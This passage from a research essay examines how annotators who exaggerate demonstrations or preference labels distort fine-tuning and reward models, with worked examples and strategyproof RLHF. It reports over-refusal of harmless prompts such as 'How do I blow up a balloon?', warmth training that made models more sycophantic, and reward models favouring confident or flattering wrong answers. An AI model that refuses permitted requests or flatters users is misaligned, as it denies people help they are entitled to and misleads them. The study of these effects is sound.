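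The same holds for whole texts in principle. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* that this kind of loss has a single minimum, where the model's outputs have the same distribution as the data. There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning can transfer a frequency from the data to the model. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes training 12 models on prompts that asked for random draws from mathematical distributions. One version of the training used only sampled answers, much as fine-tuning uses demonstrations. The models then followed the intended distributions more closely, including distributions that had not appeared in training. However, a question about mould, unlike those prompts, isn't a request for randomness.

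In practice, the model's rate may differ from the rate in the data. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each word from the writer's preceding words, but in use it continues from its own. Jelassi and colleagues found that a small model fine-tuned on code moved further from the data as its outputs got longer, though they note that their measure would rise somewhat even for a perfect model. A warning at the end of a long answer comes after this drift has had the most time to build up.

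The effect of a demonstration also depends on how the developer generates answers. If the developer always takes the most probable continuation, a model that gives a warning a 60% chance after every answer will always add one, and a model that gives it a 20% chance never will. A writer who exaggerates enough to push the chance past 50% can therefore have a much larger effect on the answers than on the probability.

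Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran one of the closest tests of how the frequency of answers in training data shapes a model's own answers. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D, and called a question unfamiliar if the model did poorly on it before fine-tuning. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the four letters. On new questions that were familiar, the fine-tuned model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved toward an even split between B and C. When all the training answers were spread evenly across the four letters, its predictions on less familiar questions moved toward that even spread instead.

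Nobody was trying to teach the model to prefer B and C, and the letters carry no information about any particular question. The model relied on the letters' frequencies when it had little else to use. Warnings may behave similarly, with the writer's exaggerated rate showing most when a question gives no clear sign of whether the answer needs a warning.

### A writer who wants 20% and shows 60%

Suppose a writer wants the finished model to add a safety warning to 20% of its answers. They put warnings in 60% of their demonstrations because they worry that the model will otherwise miss the pattern. A literal learner will add warnings to 60% of its answers. A learner that assumes writers show warnings three times as often as they want them will divide by three and recover the intended 20%.

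Suppose another writer really wants warnings on 60% of answers and includes them at that rate. The literal learner gets this right, but the learner that divides by three warns far too rarely.

| Writer | Rate wanted | Rate in demonstrations | Literal learner | Learner that divides by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 20% | 60% | 60%, too high | 20%, correct |
| Literal | 60% | 60% | 60%, correct | 20%, too low |

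Either writer could have produced 600 warnings in 1,000 answers, so the learner can't identify the writer from the demonstrations alone. It needs to get the factor of three from another source, such as a stated target or an interview with the writer.

Both mistakes are 40 percentage points in size. This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's proof that treating a teacher as literal is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher, because the proof assumes that a teacher does at least as well with a literal learner as someone who isn't teaching. The walker on the grass meets this condition, since crossing permitted grass is informative even to a literal learner, but the writer of warnings doesn't. If they had put warnings in 20% of their answers, a model that copies rates would have learned what they wanted, and by tripling the rate they made the result worse. The proof therefore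 gives no reason to prefer a literal reading of their work.

This also means that someone who understood fine-tuning and wanted to teach well would not exaggerate. They would write each answer the way they wanted the model to write it, and show each behavior as often as they wanted the model to show it, so their demonstrations would look like a literal writer's. Exaggerated demonstrations suggest that the writer is teaching the model as they would teach a person.

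A single correction factor also works only if warnings are spread randomly across answers, which they rarely are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions involve a hazard such as bleach or a ladder, and the writer wants warnings on those 200 only. To make the pattern plain, they also put warnings on 400 of the 800 harmless questions, so the demonstrations contain three times as many warnings as the writer wants. The model learns to warn nearly always about hazards and about half the time otherwise. If only 5% of real users' questions involve a hazard, the model will warn on about 52.5% of them instead of the 5% the writer wants. Dividing by three gives 17.5%, which is still more than three times too high. The right correction removes only the warnings on harmless questions.

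The overall share of refusals in the training data can reveal little about how often a model will refuse a particular kind of prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The model had learned to link refusing to that kind of prompt.

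### Refusals that make the pattern plain

A writer might open every refusal with the same apology so that each one is unmistakable, but in one experiment this style did the most harm.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request," and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only how the safety responses were written. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

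Llama-3.1-8B properly answered 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, one of two such tests, when the example refusals opened with the stock sentence and then gave the explanation. It answered 71% when the refusals contained only the explanation, and 60% when the stock sentence came at the end. The model still rejected most harmful requests in every version. In one set of harmful requests, it complied with 2% whether the stock sentence came first or the explanation stood alone. In another set, it complied with 2% when the stock sentence came first and 6% when the explanation stood alone.

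The wording of the explanation also mattered. Explanations that named the act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", led the model to answer 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 66% for vaguer ones about "this kind of behavior". Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals lead a model to react to surface features of the request, such as the words "blow up", instead of what the user means.

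Repeating the opening hindered these models' learning, and specific reasons worked better, although a teacher writing for a human reader would probably repeat the opening and keep it prominent. Kim and Kim had another language model rewrite all the refusals, so the experiment shows how the style affects a model but not how often people adopt it in order to teach. They also used a language model to judge the answers, though its verdicts agreed well with human ones.

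Tone can affect other behaviour too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models were also more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear. After warmth training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused less often on 14,000 medical questions (50 times, down from 633) but more often on 14,000 trivia questions (80 times, up from 18). The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some that the warm model worded more gently. Even so, a writer who adds politeness only to teach good manners may also teach the model other behaviour.

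### Answers the writer looked up

An annotator who doesn't know who designed a small-town bridge may look it up and write one confident sentence giving the right name. This is an ideal answer for a user, but it demonstrates something the model can't do, because the model had no reference book to consult and may never have learned the name.

This problem can arise whether or not the annotator wants to teach. Guidelines may tell annotators to check facts, and a literal writer who knows about bridges would produce the same sentence. Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, attributes the problem to the gap between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows. Behavior cloning means training by imitation. A well-informed person seldom needs to ask a question or admit ignorance, so a model that copies them will seldom do either. It will guess instead, and continue as confidently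 as the person who knew. Gao adds that a model which knows more than its demonstrator will learn to ask for information it doesn't need.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. To estimate which answers the model already knew, they asked it short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" 170 times each, in varied ways, and called an answer unknown if the model never got it right. By this measure, 36% of the answers were unknown. The researchers then built training sets of a fixed size with different shares of unknown answers.

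The model learned unknown answers much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown answers did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and was worse at other questions. When a model was trained only on unknown answers, its test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes, and its accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that had not appeared in training, so Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned a habit of answering without grounds.

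More recent work casts doubt on that explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on newer models, whose accuracy on facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught a model the countries of invented places, some with plausible names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes. All the facts were new, so if the model were simply learning to answer without grounds, both kinds should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the plausible names and by no more than 4 after training on the codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations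 in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

If interference is the main cause, training on a looked-up fact about one bridge mainly risks damaging what the model has learned about other bridges, and the developer may be able to prevent this without asking writers to leave such facts out. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its predictions drifted from those of a copy saved early in training. The drop shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

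Their measure covers only questions that the model used to answer correctly, though. Another experiment by Kang and colleagues is more relevant to questions it never could answer. They fine-tuned models on three versions of a set of trivia questions. When every example had the true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" in place of the answer, the model said more often that it didn't know as questions became less familiar. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" examples, but spread without regard to familiarity. That model learned roughly how often to say "I don't know", but whether it said so didn't depend on whether it knew the answer.

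These experiments use short answers, and demonstrations are usually longer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of crowd-written conversations, into individual claims. They then questioned Qwen3-4B, a small model, about each claim that required knowledge. By their test, the model could reliably recall 79.4% of these claims, but not the remaining fifth. The test doesn't show how many of those remaining facts the writers had looked up, or whether they would have included them in an ordinary reply.

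Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in the training answers. They kept the prompts, the number of full answers (1,777) and the number of refusals (302) the same. They tested each model by asking for 500 short biographies and for descriptions of 500 other real-world subjects.

| Known share of claims in training | Biography claims supported by evidence | Other claims supported by evidence | Biographies refused, out of 500 | True claims in all the biographies |
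|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 79.0% | 4 | 3,680 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 78.7% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 84.7% | 214 | 2,679 |

Accuracy barely changed when the share of known claims in the training answers rose from none to half. Nearly all the gain came when the researchers had removed every unknown claim, but that version of the model also refused far more often and stated fewer true facts overall. The refusals in the training data may have taught the model where its knowledge ends only once no other example contradicted them. Each version was trained on 302 refusals, yet one refused 4 biographies and another 214, which is further evidence that a behaviour's share of the data can be a poor guide to its share of the output. The result comes from one small model and one dataset, and the number of claims per training answer also varied somewhat between versions.

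Developers have begun to act on findings like these. Gekhman and colleagues say that the makers of Llama 3 aligned their training examples with what the model already knew, and *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that filters out examples the model finds unfamiliar. Another option is to relabel the unfamiliar examples. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The model trained on this set attempted 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. Its accuracy fell with further training, while the relabelled model's held steady.

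An annotator can't make these corrections alone. Whether "I don't know" is a good demonstration depends on what the model can recall, which annotators can rarely check. A writer who pretends not to know an answer in order to teach humility may be training the model to say "I don't know" when it could have recalled the answer.

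## How teaching changes a choice between two outputs

Someone writing a demonstration answer about mould on bathroom tiles can add a warning about ammonia, but an annotator comparing two answers can only choose one with a warning when the pair includes one. Unless the developer also collects strength ratings or edits, annotators control only which answer they pick and how consistently they pick answers of that kind.

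*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes letting people describe which features matter, in addition to choosing an output. It calls this a more natural way to teach, but most preference data contains only the choice.

Trying to teach the model changes an annotator's choice only when they prefer one answer but expect the other to teach the model more, as with the annotator who liked the long pumpkin answer but clicked the short one.

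### Curing a wordy model

Suppose an annotator cares about only two things, length and correctness, and scores answers like this:

$$r = -0.5 \times \text{length} + 1.5 \times \text{correct}$$

Length is in units of, say, 100 words, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When two answers differ only by one unit of length, the comparison formula gives the shorter one a 62% chance of being picked. A literal annotator therefore picks the longer answer 38 times in 100. Those choices help the reward model learn that the annotator only mildly prefers short answers.

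Now suppose the same annotator has watched the model ramble for weeks and wants to train it to stop. They still like short answers only a little more than long ones, but they pick the shorter one 95 times in 100. The best-fitting weight on length is now ln(5/95) = -2.94. Changing 33 labels in 100 has made the weight almost six times as strong.

The annotator isn't trying to teach anything about correctness, so they answer literally on pairs that differ only in correctness, and its weight stays at 1.5. The reward model may then have to compare a correct answer with a wrong one that is one unit shorter. With the literal weights, the correct answer scores 1.5 - 0.5 = 1 higher, which gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. With the taught weights, the difference is 1.5 - 2.94 = -1.44 and the chance falls to 19%, so the annotator's attempt to teach brevity has produced a reward model that favours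 the wrong answer because it is shorter.

The most consistent annotators do the most damage. Raising the share of comparisons in which an annotator picks the shorter answer from 62% to 82% adds 1 to the strength of the length weight, but raising it from 95% to 99% adds about 1.65. If the annotator never picked the longer answer, no finite weight would fit, and the result would depend on when the developer stopped training. Always choosing the shorter answer, which a person might see as just a clear lesson, is the strongest signal a set of comparisons can carry.

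The fall to 19% also assumes that no pair in the training data has a longer correct answer and a shorter wrong one. Suppose a third of the pairs are mixed in this way, a third differ only in length and a third differ only in correctness, and the annotator teaches only on the length pairs. The best-fitting weights are then about -1.78 for length and 2.34 for correctness, and the longer correct answer has a 64% chance of winning. The mixed pairs prevent most of the harm to the reward model if the annotator answers them honestly, but not if the annotator teaches on them too by choosing the short wrong answers.

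### Exaggerating everything or one thing

An annotator could also start expressing every preference more strongly, so that the fitted weights triple to -1.5 and 4.5. The ranking of answers stays the same, but the gaps between their scores grow, which matters in reinforcement learning.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that this training would ideally produce:

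$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave answer y to prompt x before reinforcement learning, r is the answer's score, and β is the size of the penalty for moving away from that earlier model. Multiplying every score by three has the same effect as dividing β by three. Either change produces a model that favors high-scoring answers more strongly and stays less close to the earlier model.

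Suppose the model can give only two answers to a question, a short wrong one and a correct one that is one unit longer. Before reinforcement learning, it gives the correct one 20% of the time. With β = 1, the three sets of weights produce very different models.

| Labels | Weight on length | Weight on correctness | Chance that the longer correct answer is preferred | Correct answers after training |
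|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | -0.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 40% |
| Everything exaggerated threefold | -1.5 | 4.5 | 95% | 83% |
| Only length exaggerated | -2.94 | 1.5 | 19% | 6% |

Exaggerating everything looks like an improvement here only because the annotator's priorities were sensible. It would push the model just as hard toward anything the reward model had got wrong. The developer can undo the exaggeration by tripling β, and might do so after noticing that the model had drifted too far, without knowing why. No value of β repairs the third row, because the short wrong answer now has the higher score. Raising β would only bring the model back toward its original 20%.

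A uniform increase in the weights isn't good evidence of teaching, either. A more careful annotator will pick the answer they prefer more often on every kind of pair, and the formula turns that consistency into larger weights. Exaggerating one feature is better evidence, because being careful would not normally make someone more consistent about length but not about correctness.

An experiment in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a fairly small number of labels that all point the same way can reverse what a reward model rewards. The researchers used votes from LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Voters there tended to reject refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 labels on the pairs where this contrast was strongest, and trained small reward models with and without the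 reversals. With the reversals, accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and the other scores hardly moved.

Lamparth and colleagues then trained a language model with reinforcement learning, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Our annotator makes the same kind of change to the score by overstating a dislike of length. The model's answers became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before reinforcement learning, so the penalty caused the change.

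They explain that features such as length and confidence tend to occur together, so when a model in training can no longer gain reward from one, it learns to use another. If they are right, an annotator who teaches brevity may also change habits of the model that the annotator never thought about. Movva and colleagues tested only the reward model, so their experiment could not have detected side effects that appear when a language model learns from that reward model.

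### Telling people what the learner is unsure about

Neither experiment involved annotators who were trying to teach. The closest evidence comes from robotics. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare simulated movements of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The participants had four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, keep it away from a laptop, and keep it away from a person. The robot started with a poor model of one goal, either avoiding the laptop or avoiding the person. In some conditions, a message before the comparisons named that goal and asked participants to focus on it.

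Ten comparisons with the message gave the robot a significantly better estimate of the goals than ten without it. Participants also found the questions easier. One said it was "definitely easier to teach the robot" when they knew what the robot was unclear about. But another wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named goal over the others, and a third preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the goals.

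The researchers' simulations show why that balance matters. The simulated person judged each pair only on the named feature, and the robot's formula allowed for this by ignoring the others. The robot learned about the named feature quickly, but when only that feature's weight had been uncertain at the start, the robot's performance peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. The answers contained no information about how much the feature should count against the rest, and because the weights had a fixed limit on their total size, the others shrank as the named weight grew. The wordy-model example has a similar problem, but the robot's formula at least accounted for which feature the person was judging, whereas a standard reward model treats every label as a judgment of the whole answer.

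The study doesn't show that people teach without being asked, because the researchers told participants to teach and gave them the goals. Participants also knew what the learner lacked, whereas annotators of language models usually have to rely on their own beliefs about what the model can do.

### When no pair shows the ideal

A reward model can also learn too strong a dislike of length from annotators who never think about the model. Suppose an annotator's ideal answer is 200 words long, and an answer loses one point for every 100 words over or under that length. Suppose also that the current model is so wordy that every answer in the data is longer than 400 words. The shorter answer in each pair is then closer to the ideal, so the annotator truthfully prefers it.

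A reward model can fit these labels perfectly with the rule "lose one point per 100 words", since no pair shows that the rule should reverse at 200 words. It will score a 20-word answer 1.8 points above a 200-word one, while the annotator would score it 1.8 points below. Reinforcement learning will first shorten the answers toward 200 words, as the annotator wants, and then keep shortening them.

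From pairs above 400 words, the developer can't easily tell whether a strong dislike of length comes from teaching or from this gap in the data. Comparing a 150-word answer with a 200-word one can help. A literal annotator usually picks the 200-word answer. One who is trying to correct a wordy model may pick the 150-word answer to push it toward shorter answers, or the 200-word answer if they expect the model to overshoot and want to show it where to stop. The result is informative only if the developer already knows the annotator's ideal length, because someone whose ideal is 150 words would choose the shorter answer without trying to teach.

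The two problems also need different remedies. More comparisons between short answers will fix the gap in the data, because a literal annotator's choices will show where the ideal lies. But if the annotator is teaching, more such comparisons may just repeat the exaggeration.

Movva and colleagues make a related distinction between the preferences a dataset can measure and the ones its annotators express. If both answers in every pair are equally secular, for example, no one can tell from the data whether people prefer secular answers. They compared two datasets whose makers had given people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In the other, a single model was prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and those differed much more in content.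 An annotator with firm views about environmental policy would have had more chance to express them in the second dataset.

Even there, the labels could mislead. After adjusting for length, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others. They read the examples and found it more likely that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions than that the annotators didn't care about the environment or wanted to stop the model preaching about it. 75% of the annotators also described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still apply the penalty to questions where sustainability matters, much as the length rule still applies below 200 words.

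### Unintended features in real reward models

Researchers have repeatedly found that reward models favor features nobody meant to reward, and length was an early example. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data tended to score longer answers higher across 4,000 outputs. Balancing the data by length did not fully solve the problem. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that reward models still struggled to learn from most pairs after balancing, and that their confident wrong predictions usually favored the longer answer.

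Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding doesn't make an answer less correct, so a good reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

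The oldest of the five models picked the correct answer about as often as chance when the two answers were similar in length, but at a high rate when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer models did worse when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The same thing happens in the worked example when the length weight reaches -2.94. This can happen without any annotator overstating anything. Fein and colleagues link the fault to the developers, who had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently went too far.

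The same researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. When the correct answer included this phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models tended to favour the one that sounded certain. On questions they would otherwise have got right, they also favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

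*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people share such preferences. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models. On average, these features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (-0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

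Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the labels the reward models had learned from. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one answer used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The models favoured the list version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the training data.

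Some of that jump may come from how wins are counted. A reward model that learned the 65.5% preference exactly would give list formatting an advantage of about 0.64 points. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a small advantage decides the winner every time, so a high win rate doesn't prove that training inflated the preference. But this can't explain why reward models favour a feature that people dislike, such as jargon. In the training data, jargon may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, and a reward model can learn to score the jargon itself highly.

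In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model before and after training on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. They had GPT-4 mark each text for 19 features and estimated how many points each feature added to the score. Harmlessness, which the developers meant to teach, lowered the score by 0.85 points before this training, other things being equal, and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards. The model had also learned from earlier data to reward eloquence, which the developers had not set out to teach, and training on these pairs reduced that bonus from 1.40 points to 0.81.

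After training, the reward model still scored the rejected answer above the chosen one in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 34% of the pairs the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. Revel and colleagues think ambiguous pairs explain part of this disagreement, since GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of the whole dataset. The 26% could include labels from annotators who were teaching, because those labels would go against the apparent quality of the answers, but it could also include careless clicks and non-attitudes.

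### Why these findings don't show teaching

An unintended weight in a reward model shows that something in the data or the training favoured a feature, but not what the annotators were trying to do. Most of the examples have simpler explanations.

People may honestly like the feature. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which describes a method for removing length preferences, notes that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. If so, some of the weight on length accurately reflects what people like. Visitors to LMArena may likewise vote against refusals because they want their requests fulfilled, though a visitor who hoped to make future models less cautious would vote the same way. In Anthropic's data, Movva and colleagues found that answers which expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often.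 That could happen because annotators found evasive answers unhelpful or because they were trying to train the model to hedge less.

Reward models also respond to some features that nobody would want to teach. Fein and colleagues found that the models' scores for multiple-choice answers depended on whether the correct answer came first or last in the list. The scores also varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. These quirks must come from something other than teaching, and a preference for length or confidence may too, even though an annotator could in principle have taught it.

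Unwanted weights can appear without human annotators. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), language models compared outputs, guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model to each model's choices, with a separate weight for sycophancy. The weight was positive for Google's Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's choices favored sycophancy even though its instructions discouraged it, so an unwanted weight doesn't show that the annotator's instructions were at fault.

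To detect teaching, a researcher would need to know what the annotators preferred on the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a rough substitute. They told most of their participants that the study was about better ways to evaluate AI-generated text, so these participants had little reason to think about what a model would learn. The annotators who labelled the training data may have known that a model would learn from their choices. If many of them had marked down long answers to make models less wordy, length should have counted against an answer more in their labels than in the participants' judgments. The correlation between length and people's choices was about the same in both groups. This is only weak evidence against widespread teaching of brevity, because the two groups judged different pairs and features that the researchers had isolated may have been easier to notice.

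## Annotators who overstate to get the model they want

The annotator who picked the shorter answer 95 times in 100 to make a wordy model more concise was teaching only if the developer also wanted shorter answers. Otherwise, the annotator was choosing strategically to get the model they wanted.

The difference between a teacher and a strategic annotator matters when the developer notices the exaggeration. Suppose an annotator has overstated a weight fourfold and the developer starts dividing it by four. A teacher who exaggerated to get a point across should be pleased that the developer has understood it. A strategic annotator needed the developer to take the labels at face value, so their best reply is now to overstate sixteenfold. Each correction gives them a reason to exaggerate more, and it also shrinks the weights reported by any honest colleagues.

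### One annotator against two

Suppose three annotators compare pairs in which one answer is 100 words longer and otherwise the same. Their true weights on the extra length are 0.2, 0.3 and -0.5, so two mildly like longer answers and the third dislikes them. A developer who averages the weights gets 0. If the third annotator answers as though their weight were -2.0, the average becomes (0.2 + 0.3 - 2.0)/3 = -0.5, which is that annotator's true weight. The median, the middle of the three values, stays at 0.2 because the third annotator's weight was already the lowest.

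With forced choices, the third annotator exaggerates by picking the shorter answer 88% of the time instead of 62%. No single click looks wrong.

To exaggerate by the right amount, the third annotator has to guess what the others want. If the other two had wanted -0.2 and -0.3, an honest rating from the third would have produced an average of -0.33. An exaggerated one would have produced -0.83, which is further from the third annotator's goal of -0.5.

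Most developers pool all annotators' choices and fit one weight instead of a separate weight for each annotator. This gives a single person less influence. The table assumes that each annotator judges the same number of pairs.

| How the developer combines the answers | All three honest | Third acts as if the weight were -2.0 | Third always picks the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three weights | 0 | -0.50 | No finite weight |
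| One weight fitted to pooled choices | 0 | -0.35 | -0.51 |
| Median of the three weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Pooling limits how far the third annotator can shift the result, because they can do no more than pick the shorter answer every time. To reach -0.5, they must pick it 99 times in 100.

Strength ratings can give one annotator more influence. Suppose the developer averages ratings from -3 to 3, and three annotators rate the longer answer 1, 1 and -1. The average favours the longer answer, but if the third annotator changes their rating to -3, it favours the shorter one. Filtering out weak preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, gives an annotator who exaggerates even more influence. Suppose each annotator judges 100 pairs and feels strongly about 20 of them. If two report this honestly and the third marks every preference as strong, the developer keeps 20, 20 and 100 labels, so the third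 annotator supplies 71% of the training data.

Annotators can also exaggerate when they rank responses. If an annotator ranks nine outputs, each output takes part in eight comparisons, so moving a rival to their favorite from second place to last changes its record from seven wins and one loss to eight losses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that reward-model training works like the Borda count, a voting method that gives candidates points for each rival they beat, when annotators differ in ways the data doesn't record. Annotators can then gain by misreporting.

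### What it means to be strategyproof

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to annotators.

In their model, each of k annotators receives a fixed set of n comparisons. Each annotator gives a weight to each of d features and values an answer at the weighted sum of its features. Honest annotators choose by the comparison formula, using their true weights. A strategic annotator picks false weights and chooses as though they were true, but can't choose which pairs to judge. Annotators care about how the finished language model behaves, and the developer wants the one with the highest average value across annotators.

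Write J_i for the value of the finished model to annotator i. Training is strategyproof if, for every annotator and whatever labels the others give,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\text{model trained on } i\text{'s honest labels})\right] \geq \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\text{model trained on } i\text{'s false labels})\right]$$

The averages are over the chance variation in an annotator's choices.

A two-person example proves that an existing method fails this test. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features. Answer B scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. Now suppose the first annotator, who doesn't care about warmth, pretends to dislike it as much as they like accuracy. A is worth 0 by their reported weights, so its total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The first annotator's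 real value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

The method in that example maximises the total. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whichever annotator is worst off. An annotator who pretends that A is worthless to them appears to be the worst off.

One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose three annotators value only accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and a fourth values only humour. Answer A is almost perfectly accurate. Answer B is useless, but it has a trace of humour, worth 0.01 to the fourth annotator, and is full of emoji, which nobody cares about. The fourth annotator claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 3, equal to the others' combined weight on accuracy. If B's emoji score is slightly higher than A's accuracy score, B wins, and the other three lose nearly everything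 so that the fourth can gain 0.01.

That example is contrived because it needs a near tie and honest annotators whose weights are well below the largest the method allows. It also concerns a method that fits each annotator's weights separately, whereas ordinary pooled training limits each person's influence to their share of the clicks. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what could happen in the worst case but run no experiments on how often it does.

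### The price of ruling it out

Their next result is that any fully strategyproof method can lose most of the available value. The proof turns an election into a training problem, with candidates as answers and voters as annotators. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more candidates can win and the rule involves no chance, the only rule that voters can't manipulate is one that always follows the same voter. With ten annotators, the favourite answer of the one who is followed might be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The method then achieves about a tenth of the possible value. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that adding chance doesn't improve the worst case, in which a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible value.

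To do better, they assume that the model can vary every feature independently, so that it can be short and accurate, short and inaccurate, or any other combination. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median across annotators, feature by feature, for every set of weights within those margins.
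4. Choose the model that does best when judged by the least favourable of these medians.

Under the assumption, only the sign of the median weight matters for each feature. Suppose you like long answers and the median is negative. Exaggerating how much you like them doesn't move the median, because your weight is already above it. Claiming to dislike them can only push the median further from what you want. So if the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no annotator could get a better result by misreporting.

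But the developer has only a limited number of comparisons from which to estimate those weights. An annotator with a faint preference for long answers may, by chance, look like someone who dislikes them, and can guard against this by exaggerating. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. The most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to the square root of d/n, so quadrupling the comparisons per person halves it. This limit also depends on how well each annotator's pairs cover everything the model might do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that exaggerating in the right direction does no harm under this method and can even help, because it keeps the sign of the estimate correct.

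Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit on how far the resulting model falls short of the best one is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

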